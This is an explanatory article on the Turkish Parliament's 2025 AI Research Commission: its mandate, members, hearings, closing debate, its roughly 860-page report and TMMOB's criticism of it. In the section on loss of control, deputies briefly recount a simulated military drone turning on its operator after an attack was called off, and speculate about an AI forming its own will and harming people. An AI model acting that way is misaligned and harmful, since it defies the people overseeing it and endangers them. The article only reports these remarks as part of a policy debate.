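# The Turkish Parliament's Artificial Intelligence Research Commission

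## What is the commission, who sat on it and what was it asked to do?

The Artificial Intelligence Research Commission was a temporary cross-party committee of the Grand National Assembly of Türkiye (TBMM), the country's single-chamber parliament. Its 22 members worked from January to May 2025 under Fatih Dönmez, a deputy of the ruling AK Party and a former energy minister. They produced a report of about 860 pages with roughly 100 recommendations, but a commission of this kind cannot make laws. Critics of the report include the Union of Chambers of Turkish Engineers and Architects (TMMOB), which objects that it covers AI mainly in terms of growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency (TMMOB, 2026).

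### What a research commission can do

Article 98 of the Turkish Constitution lists the ways the Assembly informs itself and oversees the executive. One is the *Meclis araştırması*, or parliamentary research, which the article defines as an inquiry held only to obtain information on a particular subject. English translations vary, and the law firm Moroğlu Arseven uses "Parliamentary Investigation Commission" in its summary of the founding decision. That translation could wrongly suggest that someone was under suspicion, because Turkish constitutional law has a separate procedure, the *soruşturma*, for investigating ministers over alleged crimes.

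Articles 104 and 105 of the Assembly's rules of procedure govern how a research commission is set up and how it works. A party group, or at least twenty deputies, files a motion, which waits, often indefinitely, until the General Assembly (the plenary of all deputies) holds a preliminary debate and votes on whether to open the inquiry. If the majority agrees, the plenary fixes the number of members and the party groups fill the seats in proportion to their size. The commission has three months to do its work and may take one more. It can call officials, request information from ministries, universities and other public bodies, and consult experts. It cannot examine state secrets or trade secrets, a limit that probably restricts an inquiry into AI more than most, because the maker of a commercial model would call much of it a trade secret.

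The commission's work ends with a report, and the rules provide for a general debate on it in the plenary. Deputies do not vote on the recommendations after the debate, and no ministry has to carry them out. The commission cannot table a bill as a body, so members who want a law have to sign a private member's bill like any other deputies. TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), the verbatim record of the commission's meetings, shows Dönmez telling members on 28 January that if they found a need for legislation they would say so in the report, alongside advice to the executive and messages for universities, developers and the public.

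### Six motions and one debate

In practice, the hard part is getting the majority to agree to an inquiry. The AI motions came up on 2 October 2024, the first working sitting of the new legislative year. Earlier that day, two opposition parties, the pro-Kurdish DEM and the CHP (the main one), had each asked the plenary to take up a research motion on the murder of Narin Güran, an eight-year-old girl from Diyarbakır. According to TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2024), the plenary rejected both requests. It then accepted an AK Party proposal to debate six AI motions together that evening. The same proposal removed other oversight business from the agenda for the rest of October.

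| Motion | Sponsor | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| 10/235 | Ceylan Akça Cupolo and 20 deputies (DEM) | Identify the risks of AI, define people's digital rights, create the legal framework |
| 10/837 | Yunus Emre and 20 deputies (CHP) | Follow AI and other technologies and propose ways for them to help employment |
| 10/1601 | Fatih Dönmez and 96 deputies (AK Party) | Determine the steps towards AI's gains and the legal framework; identify its social risks and take precautions |
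| 10/1602 | Group of the MHP, the AK Party's nationalist ally | Almost word for word the same as 10/1601 |
| 10/1800 | Group of Saadet, a religious-conservative opposition party | Set national targets, create the legal framework, speed up AI projects |
| 10/1801 | Group of İYİ, a nationalist opposition party | Determine strategic steps for effective and safe use |

If the motion numbers follow the order of filing, deputies filed more than 1,300 other research motions between DEM's motion and Dönmez's. İYİ's motion reached the Speaker's office on the day of the debate. So the opposition had raised the subject first, and parliament took it up when the governing party wanted it to.

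Each party group had twenty minutes, which it could split between two speakers. Mustafa Kaya of Saadet used economic history to argue for the commission. By his figures, Türkiye's income per head in 1960 was 510 dollars, ahead of Japan's 480 and South Korea's 160, but in 2017 it spent 105 dollars per head on research and development while the other two each spent 1,260. His colleague Sema Silkin Ün talked about job losses, face recognition that fails on dark-skinned women, and who is responsible for a system's mistakes. Ayyüce Türkeş Taş of İYİ reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States, China and Russia and called a commission unavoidable. Mehmet Mustafa Gürban, also of İYİ, complained that the government had spent money on motorways with guaranteed tolls and showy public buildings while others invested in AI.

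Levent Uysal of the MHP began with the size of the AI market and the need for regulation, then spent much of his speech on illegal online gambling and asked for a research commission on that subject. Osman Cengiz Çandar of DEM spent most of his time on the president's remarks about Israel, then warned about authoritarian governments' use of AI.

Akça Cupolo said she had the impression that everyone had let an AI write their speech. She admitted that her own advisers had largely used AI to draft DEM's motion, after explaining the Assembly's rules to the system. She said her party was neither wholly for AI nor wholly against it. It opposed Chinese- or Russian-style surveillance, self-regulation by companies, and a supervisor like RTÜK, the broadcasting regulator, which she described as its president's back garden. She asked that the new commission not become another place where a single party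 dominates.

None of these speakers opposed the inquiry, but their agreement has limited significance because voting for a research commission doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule. The disagreement that would matter later, over who should supervise AI and how independent that body should be, was already present in the DEM speech.

### Decision 1426 and the commission's name

The plenary approved the commission in Decision 1426, dated 2 October 2024, which the Official Gazette published on 5 October in issue 32683. According to Moroğlu Arseven's summary, the decision gives the commission 22 members and three months to work, counted from the election of its officers, and allows it to meet outside Ankara when necessary.

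The commission's official name sets out its three tasks, which are to determine what steps to take towards the gains of AI, to create the legal framework in the field, and to determine measures that prevent the risks of using AI. Most of this wording comes from Dönmez's motion, but the verb "create" does not. Dönmez and the MHP had asked for an inquiry to "determine" the legal framework, while DEM and Saadet had written "create", which the merged title kept. The name therefore overstates the commission's powers, because Article 98 allowed it only to recommend a legal framework.

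The commission's title omits two of the opposition's themes, DEM's digital rights and the CHP's concern with employment, but members were still free to raise both and did so.

### Members and officers

More than three months went by before the commission met. On 14 January 2025 its members elected four officers:

- Fatih Dönmez (AK Party, Eskişehir), chair
- Jülide Sarıeroğlu (AK Party, Ankara), a former labour minister, deputy chair
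- Büşra Paker (AK Party, İstanbul), spokesperson
- Levent Uysal (MHP, Mersin), clerk

All four posts went to the governing alliance, roughly as Akça Cupolo had feared. Decision 1426 sets the number of seats, and each party's share depends on its strength in the plenary. The meeting of 28 January gives a fair idea of the commission's party balance. Sixteen members spoke, including the chair: nine from the AK Party, three from the CHP, two from the MHP and one each from DEM and İYİ.

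The opposition members took an active part. Utku Çakırözer (CHP, Eskişehir) brought a long list of experts and was the first to raise an objection. Uysal had offered the commission a team at İstanbul Nişantaşı University that would work with it around the clock, and Çakırözer replied that it would be wrong to give the job to one department of one university when the country has more than two hundred. Dönmez later agreed with the substance of his objection. Hasan Öztürk (CHP, Bursa), a computer engineer, wanted the professional chambers to be involved. Ednan Arslan (CHP, İzmir) made the most far-reaching policy proposals, suggesting a tax on companies that profit from AI, limits on full automation and a debate about basic income. Zülküf Uçar (DEM, Van) spoke mostly about dangers, from machines that improve themselves to AI in nuclear command, and wanted members to study the reasoning behind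 Europe's rules rather than copy the text. Türkeş Taş, İYİ's speaker in the October debate, asked for Turkish professionals who build and sell products abroad, arguing that academics in Turkey were somewhat behind.

The members began with varying knowledge of AI. Türkeş Taş told the meeting that no country had AI legislation yet and that the EU would be the first. In fact, the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, had been in force since 1 August 2024 (Ergül 2025, *Türkiye'nin Yapay Zeka Hukuku*, an analysis for the think tank SETA). Uçar confused the EU with the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states with its own AI convention. Öztürk asked for someone to first come and explain to the members what AI is.

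The commission's own small staff consisted of three specialists from the Assembly, a former head of strategy at the energy ministry and one of Dönmez's advisers. Dönmez looked to the executive to write the report. He named the Presidency's Digital Transformation Office, which helped run the National AI Strategy, along with the Justice Ministry, the telecoms regulator BTK and the state research council TÜBİTAK, and said that academics might draft some chapters. The commission also planned to question several of these bodies. This is awkward because the Constitution counts such commissions as a form of oversight, but it may have been hard to avoid when the commission had four months to gather facts on everything from farming to copyright.

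### The dates, and a "vision document"

Accounts differ on when the commission began. The plenary created it on 2 October 2024, but it did not start work until January. Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament's AI commission holds inaugural meeting* dates the first meeting to 14 January 2025, the day of the elections. The official minutes list the 28 January meeting, which settled the work calendar, as number one. Dönmez called both the "first meeting" in the same opening speech.

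Under the decision, the commission's mandate began with the election of officers on 14 January. The initial three months ran to 14 April, and the one-month extension ran to 14 May. On 28 January, Dönmez was already counting on "three plus one" months and remarked that two weeks had passed. According to the minutes in TBMM (2025), the commission held its thirteenth numbered meeting on 13 May, where members discussed what the report should contain. The report was published after the mandate ended.

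In mid-February, when the hearings had barely started, Dönmez told the press what he expected from that report. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's AI research commission eyes unveiling 'vision document'* (2025) reports that he promised a text with the character of a "vision document" within a few months of the commission's last meeting. He divided the work into gains, risks and legal infrastructure, the same three tasks as in the commission's official name. The subjects under these headings were new kinds of jobs, data, ethical standards, research spending, priority areas for investment, international cooperation, and ways to bring Turkish specialists home from abroad. He also said that members were approaching the subject in a nonpartisan spirit.

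He made few commitments on legislation. He said that regulating too early can hold a technology back, while waiting too long causes other problems. If the commission concluded that Türkiye needed an AI law, he added, its report would say so and the Assembly could then take up the matter.

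## Whom did the commission hear, and what did its members conclude?

The commission held 13 numbered meetings, made three rounds of visits and organised a public summit. Most of its witnesses came from ministries, state agencies, universities and companies. Trade unions, bar associations and professional chambers took no part in the meetings, and opposition members complained about some of these absences on the last day.

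### Choosing the witnesses

Almost every member brought names of possible witnesses to the meeting of 28 January, but TBMM's minutes show that they disagreed about where to start. Mehmet Ali Çelebi (AK Party) wanted to begin with the National AI Strategy, the government's plan for 2021–2025. Its working groups already covered infrastructure, staff, data, law and ethics, so the commission could call one person from each and then ask the ministries what they had done. Türkeş Taş saw little point in hearing again from people whose documents the members already had, and preferred witnesses who could explain what was missing. Lütfiye Selva Çam (AK Party) suggested choosing the subjects before the witnesses, and the commission roughly followed that order.

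Şahin Tin (AK Party) praised the chair's list of possible witnesses, but Arslan of the CHP replied that his side had received no such list. The list was Büşra Paker's own, and she had shared it with her colleagues. She offered it to the other groups and said that it already included all but three of the names mentioned that afternoon. Dönmez asked for further suggestions by WhatsApp and closed the meeting without a vote on any witness, so the choice stayed with him and his officers.

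Some proposals had support across parties. Çakırözer (CHP) and Çam asked the commission to hear Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation abroad. Sarıeroğlu named Ufuk Akçiğit, an economist at the University of Chicago, and he and Hickok testified in March. Sarıeroğlu also wanted to hear from labour organisations, but none appears in the calendar Dönmez read out at the last meeting, according to TBMM's minutes of 13 May.

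| Date (2025) | Meeting or visit | Heard or visited |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 1: work plan | Members only |
| 3 February | Visit, Ankara | TÜBİTAK's data centre and supercomputer |
| 4 February | 2: the state's plans | Digital Transformation Office |
| 11 February | 3: telecoms and personal data | BTK; the data protection authority KVKK |
| 17 February | Visit, İstanbul | Istanbul Technical University; Koç University |
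| 18 February | 4: civil society | AI Policies Association; the IT industry association TÜBİSAD; Open Data Association |
| 25 February | 5: health | Health Ministry; Şeref Sağıroğlu; the firm HEAVY.AI |
| 11 March | 6: ethics | Merve Hickok (from Tokyo); Melike Tanberk (from England); Ahmet Ulvi Türkbağ |
| 18 March | 7: economy and digital finance | Treasury and Finance Ministry; Ufuk Akçiğit; İlker Kuruöz; Mehmet Sinan Toktay |
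| 25 March | 8: education | Education Ministry; the firm SEBİT; Veysel Bozkurt; Aras Bozkurt; a prize-winning school pupil, Oğuz Kağan Olgun |
| 8 April | 9: law | Justice Ministry; Osman Gazi Güçlütürk; Ali Göksu of the firm NewMind |
| 15 April | 10: consultancies | Deloitte; Ernst & Young; KPMG; PwC |
| 22 April | 11: farming and employment | Agriculture Ministry, with the state waterworks and forestry directorates; the statistics institute TÜİK; the employment agency İŞKUR; Asım Egemen Yılmaz |
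| 28 April | Visit, Ankara | TOBB ETÜ university, with its quantum computer and a briefing on the drone maker Baykar; the carmaker Togg |
| 30 April | 12: media and the arts | Directorate of Communications; Anadolu Agency; a private firm; Alp Doğu Eser |
| Early May | National summit, "From Data to Decision" | Five panels, about 370 seats |
| 13 May | 13: contents of the report | Members only |

State bodies spoke at six of the eight meetings between 25 February and 30 April. The four big audit and consultancy firms were the only speakers at one meeting. No leading developer of general-purpose AI models appears in the calendar.

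### The Digital Transformation Office, 4 February

Yusuf Tancan was acting head of the Digital Transformation Office, which had written the National AI Strategy with the Industry and Technology Ministry. He told the members that AI was essentially a statistical model trained on data, without feelings, consciousness or will. When he showed a video of an Uber self-driving car hitting a cyclist, Arslan called out to ask who gets punished. Tancan had no definite answer. He said it might be the inattentive person in the driver's seat or the firm that built the system, and that the responsibility of whoever had inspected it was also a question.

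According to TBMM's minutes of the session, he said the strategy had 119 measures. The government had completed 60 per cent of the action plan for 2021–2024 and had then added 71 new actions, mainly to get companies using AI, train people and develop generative AI. He did not say what was in the unfinished 40 per cent. He also said Türkiye had 25 bachelor's programmes in AI, 357 postgraduate programmes, 1,326 academics working on the subject and 1,004 AI start-ups. It ranked 53rd of 188 countries in Oxford's index of AI readiness and 34th of 83 in the one published by Tortoise Media.

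The most concrete result he reported was a model the office had developed to read mammograms. Tested on data from more than 700,000 people, it caught 87 per cent of the cases it should have flagged (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90 per cent of healthy people (its specificity). The Health Ministry's cancer screening programme had been using it since February 2024. Other schemes were much smaller. A first call for AI projects in public bodies offered up to 10 million lira per project, drew 26 applications and led to five projects.

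Tancan also listed what was lacking, putting computing infrastructure first. He pointed to American restrictions on AI chip exports, which he expected to tighten, and said Türkiye would need foreign partners to get such equipment. When Dönmez asked whether the executive needed a law, Tancan said that regulations could come first but a law should follow without delay.

Yunus Emre (CHP), whose motion was one of the six behind the commission, asked whether the state was sending students abroad to become lecturers in these new programmes. An official replied that AI students had priority for scholarships, but that he had no figures and would ask the Higher Education Council. Emre then went through the slide on cooperation with other countries. He said the entry for the United States was a general visitor programme for thousands of people from all over the world, and concluded that Türkiye had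 no bilateral cooperation on AI.

Şeyma Özcan, the office's head of international relations, called this a very accurate observation. She explained that countries do not yet mean the same thing by words such as transparency, which she had seen while negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention. The delegations spent four rounds, about a year, on whether the convention should bind private companies as well as governments. Türkiye and the EU wanted it to cover both. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan wanted to separate the two, and the final text leaves each country a choice.

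Sevilay Çelenk (DEM) asked how AI could serve democratic citizenship when private companies dominate even its military uses. Özcan spoke mostly about deepfakes in reply, counting them with fake news and propaganda among the greatest risks. Software that detects AI-made content stops working once someone changes the method of generation, so its developers are in a permanent race with the people generating the content. She thought social media platforms would have to detect such content themselves, and said that a company like Meta had the means to do so but also had to be willing.

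### The target of 50,000

The strategy set numerical targets for the end of 2025, and in January Çelebi had already told his colleagues to ask how far the government had got towards meeting them. He mentioned targets of 1,000 AI jobs in the public sector, a total of 50,000 in central and local government, and a 5 per cent contribution to GDP. In his presentation a week later, Tancan said that employment of AI specialists had risen in both the public and private sectors, but gave no number.

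Çakırözer returned to this on 13 May. He remembered the target as 50,000 AI experts, which differs from Çelebi's description, and asked the room to correct him if he was wrong. He said he had put the question to a representative of the institution that wrote the document, and quoted the reply as "Yani bunu tespit etmenin imkânı yok zaten Sayın Vekilim" (there is no way to determine that anyway). He said the state should not put showy targets in its plans if nobody can measure such a figure.

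Çakırözer was recalling an earlier hearing, so the official's exact words may have been different. But nobody at the meeting disputed the quotation, and civil servants who had worked on the subject were present. The admission is serious because the strategy was then in its last year, and without a count of the people working in AI, the government could not know whether it had met one of its main targets or what a reasonable next one would be.

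### Data, ethics, the economy and jobs

A week after Tancan, on 11 February, BTK and KVKK discussed deepfakes again, along with data security, and BTK presented a program called AZAD. KVKK had issued recommendations on personal data in AI in 2021. By the end of the hearings, members of several parties had come to see access as the main data problem, because Turkish public bodies hold a great deal of information but share little of it, even in anonymous form.

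Dönmez summed up the ethics meeting of 11 March as a discussion of social responsibility and principles of oversight. Ethics came up repeatedly in the closing debate. Sarıeroğlu said that members held different views on legislation but agreed on ethics, and wanted it at the centre of the report. Çakırözer objected to treating ethics as a separate stage, arguing that a ministry working on AI in health, for example, should have someone who knows AI ethics beside the scientists from the start, rather than a lawyer who checks the finished rules.

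The meeting with Akçiğit and the Treasury on 18 March covered digital finance and AI's effects on the whole economy. In May two deputies cited figures on the same subject. Çam cited estimates that AI could raise GDP by 15 per cent by 2035 if people trusted it and firms integrated it well, or lower GDP by 1 per cent if they did not. Aykut Kaya (CHP) said the Tortoise ranking placed Türkiye 62nd in infrastructure, 55th in commercial use and 38th in talent. He also cited OECD figures, based on LinkedIn profiles, in which only three of 48 countries had a larger net outflow of AI specialists than Türkiye.

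The CHP had wanted employment in the commission's mandate, but the subject shared the meeting of 22 April with farming, forest fires and official statistics. The members did not agree on a common policy. Sarıeroğlu expected some occupations to disappear and others to emerge, and called for new planning, starting with school curricula. Paker admitted that she did not really understand the field, but thought the state might have to slow the change or plan a transition. Çam was less worried, partly because the audience at the summit had shown little fear of losing their jobs. As she noted, those people already used AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

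### The closing positions of 13 May

Fifteen members spoke besides Dönmez: seven from the AK Party, four from the CHP, two from DEM, one from the MHP and Sema Silkin Ün, who had spoken for Saadet in October. İYİ's member did not speak.

The members agreed most widely on the need for a permanent parliamentary commission on AI. AK Party, CHP and MHP deputies all asked for one, as did Silkin Ün. The Assembly already has a Digital Media Commission, but Öztürk, who sits on it, said that it concentrates on the press, copyright and communication. Çam, another member, imagined the new commission absorbing it. The Speaker, Numan Kurtulmuş, had backed the idea of a permanent commission at the summit, and Paker felt that they had practically been promised one.

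Most of the same people also wanted a public body to coordinate the ministries' work, but they proposed different kinds. Silkin Ün and Öztürk wanted a high-level board that could later become a ministry. Cahit Özkan (AK Party) proposed a presidency for data and AI, modelled on the agency he credited with Türkiye's success in armed drones. Çakırözer had noticed a mood of "what do we do now?" at the Digital Transformation Office since a separate cybersecurity authority was created, and asked for an effective body that would not become a cumbersome bureaucracy. None of them explained how to keep such a body independent of the government, the point DEM had stressed most in October.

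The CHP's members talked most about resources. TÜBİTAK's supercomputer impressed Çakırözer until he learned that academics need an appointment to use it. He concluded that the country had to spend more on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and on the energy to run them. He was wary of universities opening AI programmes everywhere and thought the money would do more good in doctoral programmes, with better pay to keep the graduates in Türkiye. He also urged public bodies to share anonymised data more freely, above all in health and farming, where the country has plenty. Öztürk suggested an investment bank for technology and a compulsory mark on AI-made content, which Uysal of the MHP also supported. Gizem Özcan asked for a public-service perspective alongside the private sector's.

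For DEM, Çelenk read out five demands:

- a legal duty of algorithmic transparency
- human oversight of decisions based on AI
- a constitutional guarantee for personal data
- ethics boards with powers of supervision
- teaching about AI from an early age

She tied them to free expression. Recent Turkish laws in this area, such as the 2020 social media law and the later disinformation law, had only made her party uneasy. She wanted rules that made the internet safer without restricting what people may say. Her colleague Uçar focused on discrimination. He asked that the social effects of any public or private system be assessed before it goes into use, and that there be a way to cancel wrong decisions and compensate the people harmed. He also warned that heavy regulation could slow the technology down.

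The AK Party's members disagreed with one another more than with some of the opposition. Ayşe Böhürler recalled testimony that AI systems are biased against women, old people and the disabled, and proposed a quota for women in the teams that build them, or at least support for hiring them. She wanted the Justice Ministry to help define new categories of crime that AI makes possible, and protection for people whom a system wrongly identifies, as face recognition has done in war. Her views were close to those of Çelenk and Uçar. Özkan, by contrast, thought the greatest danger was data protection rules that hold back Turkish firms while citizens give details of their private lives to American apps. Paker also opposed writing a law with only security in mind, and wanted the state to share anonymised data with companies and build data centres for them.

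### Did anyone mention loss of control?

The danger of AI escaping human control came up mainly on the first day. Uçar told the story of a simulated American drone that turned on its operator after he called off an attack, and added that the United States denied any such test had taken place. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, as saying that AI's creators do not know how their systems learn. Tin worried about robots that build robots and gain control of nuclear weapons. Dönmez brought up "super AI". He said it had not yet surpassed human intelligence, but asked what would happen if it did so in ten or twenty years, or sooner, formed a will of its own and began to harm people.

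The commission never held a meeting on the fear that people might lose control of advanced AI. On 13 May Uçar did not return to the subject, and Böhürler came closest to addressing it. She quoted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that by 2050 a single computer would equal all human brains together, and proposed a scientific ethics commission under the Presidency, chiefly for the merging of genetics with AI. Çelebi wanted about 70 per cent of the report to cover benefits and 30 per cent ethical and philosophical concerns. Kaya's plan for approving high-risk systems in health, finance and critical infrastructure was the closest to a practical safeguard, but he justified it by privacy and public trust. The members knew of the fear of losing control, and some shared it, but they developed no policy for it.

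### Complaints about procedure

Nearly everyone thanked Dönmez for his courtesy, and the opposition's criticism was mild. Çelenk said this and other commissions turn down her party's suggestions for witnesses so often that it stops making them. She would have liked to hear Yaman Akdeniz of the Freedom of Expression Association and the technology writer Füsun Sarp Nebil. Çakırözer had asked early on for the subjects of upcoming meetings so that members could propose witnesses in time, but had not received them. He regretted that the professional chambers had not come to talk about jobs and that the Union of Turkish Bar Associations had not been at the session on law.

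Dönmez answered that some names had overlapped and that time had run out for the rest. He had asked the Chamber of Computer Engineers and the bar associations for written opinions, and would also approach the unions, the chambers of commerce and TMMOB. All public bodies would receive a questionnaire about their capacity, the risks they saw and any need for legislation. The written replies would add the missing views, but deputies could not question the respondents as they had questioned Tancan.

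The other complaint was that members had no draft to discuss, only one slide with the planned chapter headings. Çelenk had just returned from a meeting of parliamentarians in South Africa where everyone received the draft declaration days in advance, and she and Çakırözer both thought a text would have made the last session more useful. Çakırözer asked whether they would see one. Dönmez said yes, but the commission's mandate ended the next day, so any discussion of the draft would have to be informal. Paker hoped to finish the report by September or October. She thought it might be the longest any research commission had produced, because each of their meetings could have been the subject of a separate commission.

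## What does the final report recommend, and what do its critics say?

The commission recommends a Turkish AI law, a central AI authority, a permanent parliamentary commission and more public support for Turkish AI. TMMOB welcomes a few of the proposals, mainly those on auditing and labelling. Its two strongest objections are that the commission set new targets without checking what happened to the old ones, and that it left the new authority's powers undefined. TMMOB also has an interest in the outcome, because it wants the power to audit AI products itself.

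### The text and its dates

Büşra Paker had hoped to finish the report by September or October 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's parliamentary commission calls for new AI laws to lead globally* describes the 860-page text as a completed draft. *Türkiye's digital independence* (Özdemir, 2026), an opinion piece published on 2 March in the pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak, treats the report as finished. TMMOB's critique, dated 1 April, quotes it by page number. It is unclear whether either piece used the draft or a later version. The text was probably circulating by early March 2026, more than nine months after the mandate ended, but the Speaker may have received it on another date. In August, the minister who wrote the foreword to *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026), the AI Action Plan for 2026–2030, listed the report among the plan's sources.

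Opposition members can attach dissenting opinions to a research commission's report. None of the reactions from spring 2026 mentions any, but this is weak evidence that none were attached, because neither Özdemir nor TMMOB was writing about the parties' positions.

The passages TMMOB quotes suggest that the executive summary covers the benefits of AI on page 2, the dangers on pages 3 and 4, and the state's existing programmes on pages 6 and 7. The recommendations have their own numbered section. TMMOB comments on 32 of them, mostly without quoting them, so readers have to infer what some of them are about from its comments.

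According to Hürriyet Daily News, the commission thinks Türkiye's advantages are its young and relatively educated population, universities, location and experience in the defence industry. The weaknesses it lists are poor access to good data, too few specialists, gaps in digital infrastructure and regulations that slow innovation. It thinks the country could lead in health, education, farming and defence.

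### About a hundred recommendations

The main proposals fall into seven groups. The numbers in brackets are the commission's own, where TMMOB cites them.

| Area | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Law | A Turkish AI law, with certification of trustworthy AI (27); rules on malicious use (32, 33) and intellectual property (37); a mark on AI-made content (55); a ban on systems that manipulate human will |
| Institutions | The AI authority (19); a Digital Talent Office (24); a National Crisis and Disaster Management Centre that uses AI (25); an AI ethics council; a permanent parliamentary commission on advanced technologies |
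| Security | A National AI Security Strategy |
| Data and language | Common data standards for public bodies (21, 22); Turkish language models (16); a national language data set; a National Data Strategy |
| Hardware | Domestic chips and data centres (5) |
| People | Bringing researchers home (3); protecting children and young people (48); changes to schooling (67); prompt engineering as an occupation (68) |
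| Economy | Regional leadership by 2030 (1, 14); AI for farmers (9); support for developers (80, 81) |

The commission wants the law to fit Türkiye's own social, economic and security needs rather than copy a foreign model. TMMOB notes that the executive summary mentions two AI laws in preparation, while recommendation 27 refers to a single Turkish AI law, so it isn't clear how many laws the commission expects. Certification was already part of the National AI Strategy, which included a stamp for trustworthy AI, and TMMOB asks what progress the government has made on the stamp since.

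Hürriyet Daily News describes the 2030 goal as becoming a global frontrunner, whereas TMMOB's comments refer to regional leadership by that year and global power later. TMMOB thinks 2030 is too soon even for the regional goal, because the laws, networks and data centres should have come first.

The commission is backing work on language models that others have already begun. Özdemir points to a TÜBİTAK model trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and to Baykar's T3 AI, which has a target of a trillion. Meta used about 15 trillion for its Llama 3 models in 2024, though a model meant mainly for Turkish may not need as many. Commenting on recommendation 16, TMMOB says that language models already exist and asks what the new work would add. A reasonable answer would be better performance in Turkish and less dependence on foreign companies, but the commission would need a way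 to measure both.

### The 50–60 billion dollar figure

In the executive summary, the commission writes that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could by itself add 2 to 2.5 trillion lira (50–60 billion dollars) a year to GDP within ten years. TMMOB asks what data and method produced the figure.

The figures probably come from Implement Consulting Group's *Yapay zekanın Türkiye'deki ekonomik potansiyeli* (2024), a study that Google commissioned. It gives the same dollar range over the same ten years, and also claims that generative AI alone could produce this gain. Its lira figure is lower, at 1.2 to 1.4 trillion, because it uses the 2023 exchange rate of about 24 lira to the dollar. The commission's figures imply a rate of 40 or slightly more, roughly the rate in the second half of 2025, so someone seems to have kept the dollar figures and updated the lira conversion.

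The study reaches its total in three steps:

- Workers in 55 per cent of jobs become more productive by using generative AI, which adds 42–48 billion dollars.
- In another 4 per cent of jobs, AI takes over much of the work and people move to other tasks, which adds 10–12 billion.
- Some of those who change occupation are less productive in the new one, which costs about 2 billion.

The estimated gain equals about 5 per cent of Turkey's 2023 GDP. It depends on Turkish firms and workers adopting generative AI widely, and Implement Consulting Group acknowledges great uncertainty about how capable the technology will become and how fast it will spread. The group adds that ordinary growth forecasts may already include part of the gain. It estimates that a five-year delay in adoption would shrink the gain to 1 per cent of GDP, or 6–9 billion dollars.

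In the sentence TMMOB quotes, the commission calls the gain a potential one but attaches none of these conditions. TMMOB's question is therefore fair, even if the number can be traced to a source. Google sells generative AI, so a second estimate from someone else would be useful. The number also matches the National AI Strategy's old target of 5 per cent, and TMMOB asks how the commission could forecast such growth without first establishing how far the country had got.

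On page 7, in the summary, the commission cites support of 539 million lira for 477 AI start-ups, or about 1.1 million lira each. TMMOB calls the amounts very low and puts an experienced specialist programmer's gross pay at 150,000 lira or more. If that is a monthly wage, the average grant would pay for one such programmer for seven or eight months. This is useful to a very young company, but it won't pay to train a large model.

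### What the commission counts as a risk

The executive summary lists three broad dangers. Unfair algorithms could cause a crisis of justice that shakes all of society. Deepfakes, which imitate real people's faces and voices, could interfere with elections or stir up unrest. Türkiye could also lose its digital sovereignty because a few global companies control the graphics processors and software that AI needs.

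Hürriyet Daily News also reports the commission's concerns about particular sectors. In health, the commission worries that privacy failures and cyberattacks could destroy public trust. In defence, it fears that terrorist organisations could use AI against much stronger opponents. In education, it is concerned about pupils' data and about schools buying digital systems that don't work together.

These are mostly problems of misuse, privacy and dependence. They don't include the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI, which Dönmez and Uçar both raised on the first day.

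Some of the safeguards are concrete. Besides the mark on AI-made content, TMMOB welcomes recommendation 38, which it says concerns auditing AI applications open to the public and monitoring them in use. It also approves of recommendation 42 and asks for independent auditing powers under it. But an audit is a safeguard only if someone decides what to test, what counts as a failure and what happens to a product that fails. TMMOB found no rules on who would have the power to make these decisions.

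According to Hürriyet Daily News' summary, the proposed ban on manipulation would cover AI systems that manipulate human will or push people into actions they would not otherwise take. Read literally, that includes much ordinary advertising. The EU AI Act's ban is narrower, applying only when a system seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A Turkish law would also need a threshold of some kind, or the courts would have to set one.

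TMMOB's most political criticism concerns who might misuse AI. Responding to the passage on deepfakes, it asserts that the country's own leaders have used AI unethically and that personal data held by public bodies has been stolen or sold to companies. It cites no cases, but it asks how to stop a government from using AI and citizens' data for its own political ends, a question that the commission's list of dangers leaves out. TMMOB calls recommendation 58 correct, then asks the same question about it. DEM's members had expressed a similar worry in the hearings. An AI authority that answers to the government would be poorly placed to deal with such misuse.

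### Old targets and new ones

TMMOB's first general complaint is that the commission does not establish a starting point by describing how mature AI is in Türkiye, how many specialists the country lacks or how many of the National AI Strategy's targets the government met. TMMOB sees a great risk in planning new actions without comparing the goals with the present situation.

TMMOB then applies this criticism to individual recommendations. The commission wants to bring researchers home, so TMMOB asks how many have returned, what they work on now and what became of the research on returning specialists that the strategy had promised to publish. It also asks whether any AI product has become a recognised brand, another of the strategy's targets. For recommendation 11, on international AI indexes, it asks which indexes the commission means. In a more favourable account, Özdemir reports that Türkiye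 has risen from 44th to 34th place since 2021, but the questions about jobs and researchers can't be answered from a ranking.

Besides the 477 start-ups, the commission reports in its executive summary that more than thirty universities have bachelor's programmes in AI and more than thirty have AI laboratories or research centres. But these figures only count what the state has opened or paid for. As TMMOB points out, a new department cannot be accredited until it has had four years to produce graduates, so none of the new ones is accredited yet, and nobody knows whether their graduates will find work.

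The same problem affects one of the summary's success stories, the Turkish Brain Project, which uses AI to find abnormalities in MRI scans. TMMOB asks whether hospitals use it widely and whether anyone has evaluated its effects. The commission had heard better evidence for the mammogram model.

This objection is valid. The commission had already learned from the hearings that there was no count of AI experts, and it could have made collecting such figures its first recommendation.

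### Repetition and too many institutions

TMMOB suspects that the commission repeated itself to reach a hundred recommendations. It would have preferred a few strategic goals that the public could follow and auditors could measure. It doesn't list the duplicates, but it answers four pairs of recommendations together. In three of the pairs, the recommendations are next to each other in the list and could simply cover two sides of one subject. The fourth pair, numbers 1 and 14, is better evidence of repetition because the two are far apart, yet TMMOB could answer both with a single reply about leadership by 2030. The charge is plausible, but 32 comments are too few to settle it for the whole list.

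A long list also lets a ministry carry out the twenty easiest items, report progress and leave the hard ones alone, a problem TMMOB only hints at. The commission could have made this harder by ranking its proposals and assigning each a responsible body and a deadline.

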